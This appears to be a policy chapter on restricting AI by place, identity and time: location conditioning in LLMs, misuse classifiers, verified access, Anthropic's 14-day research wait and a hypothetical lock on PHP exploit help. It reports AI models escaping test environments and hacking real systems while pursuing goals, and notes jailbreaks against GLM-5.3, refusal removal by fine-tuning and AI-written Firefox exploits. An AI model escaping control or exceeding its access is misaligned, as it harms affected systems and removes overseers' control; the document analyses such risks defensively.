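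The server still needs a classifier to decide which pictures the rule forbids. Checking only the user's words is risky. Asato says the company admits rewriting users' requests and adding graphic details, and a filter that ran before this step would miss those additions. A classifier that examines the finished picture would catch them, but it may not be able to tell a real person from an invented one. For edits, a better method is to compare the uploaded photo with the result and refuse if the person has lost clothing.

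The company could also add the user's location, and what to refuse there, to the language model's instructions. This needs hardly any new software. However, the model may not follow the instructions, and including the location may change its answers to unrelated requests.

### What happens when a model knows the user's location

Col and Chan (2026) measured that second problem in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*. They gave five language models requests that had nothing to do with geography, such as writing a metaphor about time, and told them the user was in one of 193 countries. They counted how often the answer mentioned that country. When they told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the user was in Kiribati, its metaphor began "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

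The researchers gave the location in a short profile before the user's message, in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), or in both. They tested each combination of model and method with 100 open-ended requests per country, or 19,300 in total, except for GPT-5-nano with both methods, which had only 5,363. Without a location, no model mentioned the country in more than 0.04% of answers.

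| Model | System prompt | Profile before the message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

The true effect could be larger, because the count relied on finding words from the country's name and would miss a story set in Bishkek that never mentioned Kyrgyzstan. But one version of the system prompt included the instruction "avoid being generic", which may have led the model to add local details. A provider with a more neutral prompt might see lower rates.

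Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama then used that word in 0.5% to 2.9% of its answers, sometimes as if it were a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan conclude that the profile's format affects the model even without a real location. The examples support this, but the size of the effect is uncertain, because "unknown" is an ordinary word that can appear in a story anyway. A fair comparison would count how often Llama used it without a profile.

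Col and Chan tried to fix this by further training Llama and Qwen on examples that gave the same neutral answer for every country, so that the models would learn to ignore the location. This didn't work, as Llama's rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%, and both changes were small enough to be chance. They infer that light retraining can't remove the behavior, but they tried only one method on two small models.

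The researchers did not test the simplest remedy, telling the model to use the location only for a particular rule. Their results suggest that where the location is placed matters. Moving it from the user's message to the system prompt cut unwanted mentions from 16.0% to 3.8% with Claude, but increased them with GPT-5-nano.

The study did not test image editing or whether a model refuses a request in one country and accepts it in another, so it can't show how well an instruction would have enforced X's rule. It does give providers a reason to keep the location out of the model's input when the model has no other use for it. The server can look up the country and, where the rule applies, instruct the model not to show real people in revealing clothing, without including the user's location.

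## Restricting dangerous capabilities of frontier models

Some frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, can find flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Developers also worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most people who ask for help in either field have legitimate reasons. For example, a security team looks for flaws in its own software to fix them, and a vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus infects cells.

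### Classifiers for hacking and biology

The basic safeguard is a context restriction, in which a classifier blocks text that seems to help with an attack or a weapon. Anthropic added such classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with only a basic technical education.

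OpenAI described a two-stage check for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent two months later. A fast classifier first flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answers in those conversations would be dangerous. This saves a lot of computing. Suppose 2% of conversations concern biology and the slow check uses 50 times as much computing as the fast one. If the fast check uses 1 unit, running the slow check on everything would use 50 units per conversation, while the two-stage version uses an average of 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2. However, a dangerous request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 95% of the dangerous requests it receives, together they catch about 90%.

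The quality of these safeguards varies widely between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a 2026 study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison probably favors Claude, but the choice of tests alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

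Classifiers that succeed against simple techniques may still not be good enough for the next model. Two months after that study, Anthropic held back new models because its classifiers fell short.

### Verified users and staged release

A classifier can't distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal if both send the same request. Providers therefore also restrict some capabilities by identity, giving people they have checked more access than the public.

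In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. The defenders therefore had a head start of about four months over anyone relying on open-weight models.

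It is hard to say how much safer those months made anyone. The 10,000 figure counts flaws that defenders found, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The figure also doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found first. But a defender who finds a flaw in May can at least start fixing it in May, which would have been impossible if everyone had received the model on the same day and attackers had moved faster.

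OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders who are short of money. This addresses a weakness of identity checks: large companies pass them easily, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software may lack the time, paperwork or budget.

Identity checks are also harder to run on a chatbot's users than on a data centre's customers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a company renting computers to train a model is typically a large customer with a long job, so the supplier can look into who it is. Requests to a finished model are tiny, arrive in huge numbers, and often come from other software. Monitoring each one also intrudes more on users' privacy. Verified accounts are valuable, so people will try to steal them or buy them from resellers,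 as they did with ordinary ChatGPT accounts in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer the service.

### Anthropic's pause and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced several further restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but developers should slow down enough to make it safe. Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason: the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic itself decides when they meet that standard.

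Anthropic is also experimenting with making its own staff wait 14 days before they use each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making models more powerful. Unlike the other restrictions, this one addresses the danger that the model itself might misuse its capabilities. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. The wait gives testers a chance to notice such a fault before a new model helps to build its successor. One of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better AI systems with little human involvement.

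The wait sets Anthropic's research back only slightly, since its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers do what would have taken 14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days for each new model. A delay this short hardly slows anything down, so almost all of the wait's benefit to the rest of the world comes from what the testers find.

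The 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which should find it easy to enforce because it controls every copy of the model and knows which employees use it. Outsiders would normally have to take the company's word that its researchers comply, but Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access, which may let them check.

### What each restriction depends on

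| Restriction | Depends on | What it withholds | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Context | Answers that seem to help with an attack or a weapon | No set date |
| Project Glasswing | Identity | A whole model, from everyone except chosen defenders | When the developer releases the model more widely |
| Pause on general release | Identity | New frontier models, from the general public | When the classifiers are good enough |
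| 14-day wait | Time and purpose | Use of a new model for capabilities research | After 14 days |
| Country and ownership rules | Place and identity | The whole service | When the customer moves or changes owner |

Only the 14-day wait is based on time. The gaokao locks could follow a timetable because everyone knew when the exam would start and when the answers would stop being useful. Help with a biological weapon is equally dangerous at all times, so restricting it only at certain times makes no sense. Hacking is an intermediate case, because a particular software flaw is most dangerous from when attackers learn of it until users install the fix, a period with a beginning and an approximate end.

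Place plays a smaller part than one might expect because attackers and their victims can be anywhere. A rule about the attacker's country therefore does not protect any particular group of people. Country rules matter more when a developer or government worries about a rival state, as with Anthropic's ownership rule and the American export directive of June 2026.

### Ansari's twenty controls

Governments that want to rely on such restrictions need to know which already work. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, tried to find out in September 2026 by rating 20 controls on how people use a finished model. Existing rules mostly don't address such use. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that doesn't count the computing power used to run the model.

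The controls fall into three groups: monitoring what a model is used for, verifying what its operator reports, and enforcing limits. Ansari gave each control one of four ratings:

1. **Currently deployable.** At least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use.
2. **Near-term.** The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion.
3. **Requires research.** Important components are missing, and supplying them would take roughly five to ten years.
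4. **Speculative.** The control exists only as an academic idea.

The ratings rest on evidence from four AI vendors and academic work. Where the two kinds of source disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person then independently rated seven of the controls, agreeing exactly on five and choosing a rating one step more cautious on the other two. This weakly suggests that Ansari's ratings may be slightly generous. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven controls, either figure could easily have been quite different.

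Fifteen of the 20 controls got the top rating, which covers only whether their building blocks are in use. A provider that runs a classifier for its own purposes already has the technology for a legally required one, but a regulator would also want to know how often the classifier fails and whether the provider can quietly switch it off.

Ansari considered who might try to defeat each control, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer (the organisation that runs the model for its users), the user, and someone who modifies the model or builds software around it. The top ratings hold against users of low or medium capability when the deployer cooperates. None of the 20 controls is adequate against a highly capable deployer backed by a state, because such a deployer owns the computers the control has to run on and can report running one model while running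 another.

Given that finding, the controls can't be the basis of an international agreement in which each side fears that the other is cheating. Each government would need evidence from outside the deployer's own reports, such as inspections or controls built into the chips. The controls are still useful against most criminals, who don't run state data centres.

Fine-tuning, or further training, can remove a model's trained refusals. Classifiers, identity checks and other restrictions outside the model can still apply if the modified model runs on the provider's platform, as when a company fine-tunes it through the provider's own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it at home can remove its refusals and avoid the outside restrictions too. Ansari rates models that major commercial providers run and treats downloaded models as a gap in coverage.

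### How long until an open-weight model catches up

That gap limits how long most restrictions matter. Once an open-weight model can do what a provider has been withholding, anyone who can run that model can get around the restriction. Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
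| AISI | 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, gives the longest estimate for hacking. GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, and it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so comparing their figures can't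 show whether the gap was widening or narrowing during 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model on a combined index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 337, became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. An average over time, like the four months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is therefore a better guide for planning than the figure on any one date.

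These estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer has a capability for two months before releasing it, and tells others about it, the world has two months longer to prepare than the published lag.

Restricting a closed model might also lengthen the lag. Some developers improve their models by training them on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* news for 30 September 2026 includes an announcement about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. A model that only a few hundred trusted defenders can use is much harder to distill. There seems to be no estimate of how much of the open-weight models' progress depends on distillation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

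The largest open-weight models take some skill to run and need expensive hardware or a rented server, which keeps out some casual misusers, but only temporarily. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less before.

The lag between closed and open-weight models protects only against tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. If a model already available for download can do an attacker's task, the lag for that task is zero, however far ahead the closed models are overall.

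### A 14-day lock on a newly disclosed flaw

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a case where a time restriction on a dangerous capability might make sense. PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. By then, websites had been going offline for two days, and the EU's cybersecurity agency and its British counterpart had advised organisations to disconnect vulnerable systems.

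Constantin reports that the security firm Calif found the first of the two flaws in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company that is part of Google, independently found both some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif used only models that were generally available, so an attacker could have done the same.

Suppose the leading providers had agreed that, for 14 days from the release of the fix, they would refuse to write attacks on these two flaws. Everything else, including help with installing the fix, would have stayed available. This agreement would have combined a time restriction with a context restriction and ended on 4 November.

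The effect would depend mainly on whether attackers had a good substitute. The inputs below are illustrative, not measured. The formula for misuse prevented gives 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.27 if substitutes are available, and 0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.77 if there are almost none. The table applies these results to 1,000 would-be attackers and also includes 20,000 defenders who want the same kind of code to test their own servers or write software that detects attacks.

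| | Substitutes available | Almost no substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Catch rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Displacement | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attackers who get no help, out of 1,000 | 270 | about 770 |
| Defenders who get no help, out of 20,000 | 5,400 | about 15,400 |
| The same, if 80% of defenders have verified access | 1,080 | about 3,080 |

In both columns, the lock leaves 20 defenders without help for every attacker. Closing off substitutes doesn't improve that ratio, because it affects both groups alike. The true ratio could be worse, since a company may forbid its security staff to download unvetted models, a rule that doesn't constrain criminals.

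Verified access improves the ratio much more. Exempting 80% of the defenders reduces the number left without help to four per attacker. Some attackers would also get verified accounts. If 5% did, the catch rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.855, and the share of attackers stopped in the second column would drop only from 77% to 73%.

Blocking help with building a working attack also hurts defenders less than attackers. Updating, which PHP's maintainers called "the only safe choice", doesn't require one. The block would most hurt defenders who can't update quickly, perhaps because an update would break an old application, and who need to know whether some other protection stops the attack.

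An attack that arrives two weeks late still has some value, unlike a late exam answer, because some servers still lack the fix. If the number of unprotected servers halves every week, a quarter remain vulnerable after two weeks, so an attacker who has to wait does a quarter of the damage. The lock then prevents about 20% of the total damage if substitutes are available (0.27 × 0.75) and about 58% if there are almost none (0.77 × 0.75).

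Even those figures assume that attackers work alone, but an attack program is easy to copy. With almost no substitutes, about 230 of the 1,000 attackers still get help. If each of them has only a 1% chance of posting the finished program online, the chance that at least one does is about 90% (1 − 0.99²³⁰). After that, the others don't need a chatbot. The lock would still have delayed them until the first posting, perhaps by a few days.

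### What happened instead

No provider appears to have announced such a lock for the PHP flaws. The organisations involved tried to control who knew about the flaws and left the models' abilities unchanged. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others to prepare fixes and protections before the disclosure. OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan for future flaws that AI finds. According to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

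Secrecy of this kind covers the period before the fix comes out, when a lock on chatbots would work poorly. To refuse requests about an undisclosed flaw, a provider would have to specify what its classifier should detect, and a pattern of odd refusals might show attackers where to search. The two days of disconnected websites before the release show that the secrecy didn't quite last.

After the fix is released, the flaw can no longer be kept secret, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the change was meant to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers with AI needed two weeks to turn the bug into working attacks. An attacker with the fix as a guide might need less time.

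### Why a short lock might be worth having

Supporters of a short, targeted restriction argue that it can help without stopping every attacker. In the first days after a flaw is disclosed, each hour in which fewer people have a working attack gives more administrators time to install the fix. This matters most when responders are already overstretched. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a month in which so many critical flaws became public that some people called it "Black October", and mentions reports that emergency responders were under strain. A restriction that stopped even a quarter of the attackers for two weeks would have reduced the responders' load.

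The restriction would also be less disruptive than the alternatives. During the PHP emergency, organisations took whole websites offline, which blocks far more than a chatbot lock would, much as an Iraqi internet shutdown blocks far more than a gaokao lock. A refusal that covers two named flaws and expires on a published date affects very few requests. The fixed end date also prevents the restriction from lasting because nobody remembers to lift it, provided that the provider keeps to the date. Safaricom did not always do so when it restricted Telegram in Kenya.

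Closed models are still ahead of open-weight models in hacking, by much longer than 14 days. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. For an attack that only those closed models can write, the second column of the table is more accurate. The least skilled attackers, who depend most on AI, are probably the least likely to set up their own model.

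### Why it might achieve little

The main objection is that attackers already have a substitute. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap and that governments could no longer limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Given CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2, this was an overstatement at the time, but the evidence for it became much stronger in the autumn.

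*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested almost exactly the task that a 14-day lock would forbid. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix some time before users receive it in an update. The researchers had GLM-5.3 work out the underlying flaws from such fixes. It produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If a victim merely opened a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

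The model was free to download, so no provider's refusal would have affected those attacks. Its own safeguards are weak, and the previous version seems to have had no effective ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. A thousand dollars is a serious expense for a bored teenager but not for a criminal gang, so the lock would mostly stop the people who would have done the least damage.

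The Firefox result puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that there are no substitutes. It doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 could have attacked PHP, because browsers and web servers fail in different ways and some fixes reveal more about the flaw than others. It also shows that a lock that starts when users get the update may start too late, because the flaw becomes visible as soon as the code of the fix is visible.

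Defenders who run into refusals may also switch permanently to an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities are useful to defenders as well. If security teams concluded from refusals that closed models are unreliable in an emergency, providers would no longer see much legitimate work, and unusual requests would be harder to spot without that ordinary traffic for comparison.

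The evidence from October 2026 favors the objections for flaws like the ones in PHP, but it would not for a task that only the newest closed models can perform. To find out which case applies, a provider could give the fix to the best open-weight model before announcing a lock and see whether that model produces a working attack. If it does so for $1,000, the lock would mainly inconvenience defenders, but if it fails repeatedly with a much larger budget, two weeks of refusals could be well worth the trouble. Providers would have to repeat the test each time a new open-weight model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, the day the hypothetical PHP lock would have ended.

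The case for short restrictions is weaker for biology than for software security. Software users can install a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes at least months, so a 14-day refusal would end long before anyone was better protected. Permanent classifiers with exceptions for verified researchers suit biological risks better. Open-weight models still limit how long this protection lasts, and the months gained help only if governments and laboratories use them to prepare.
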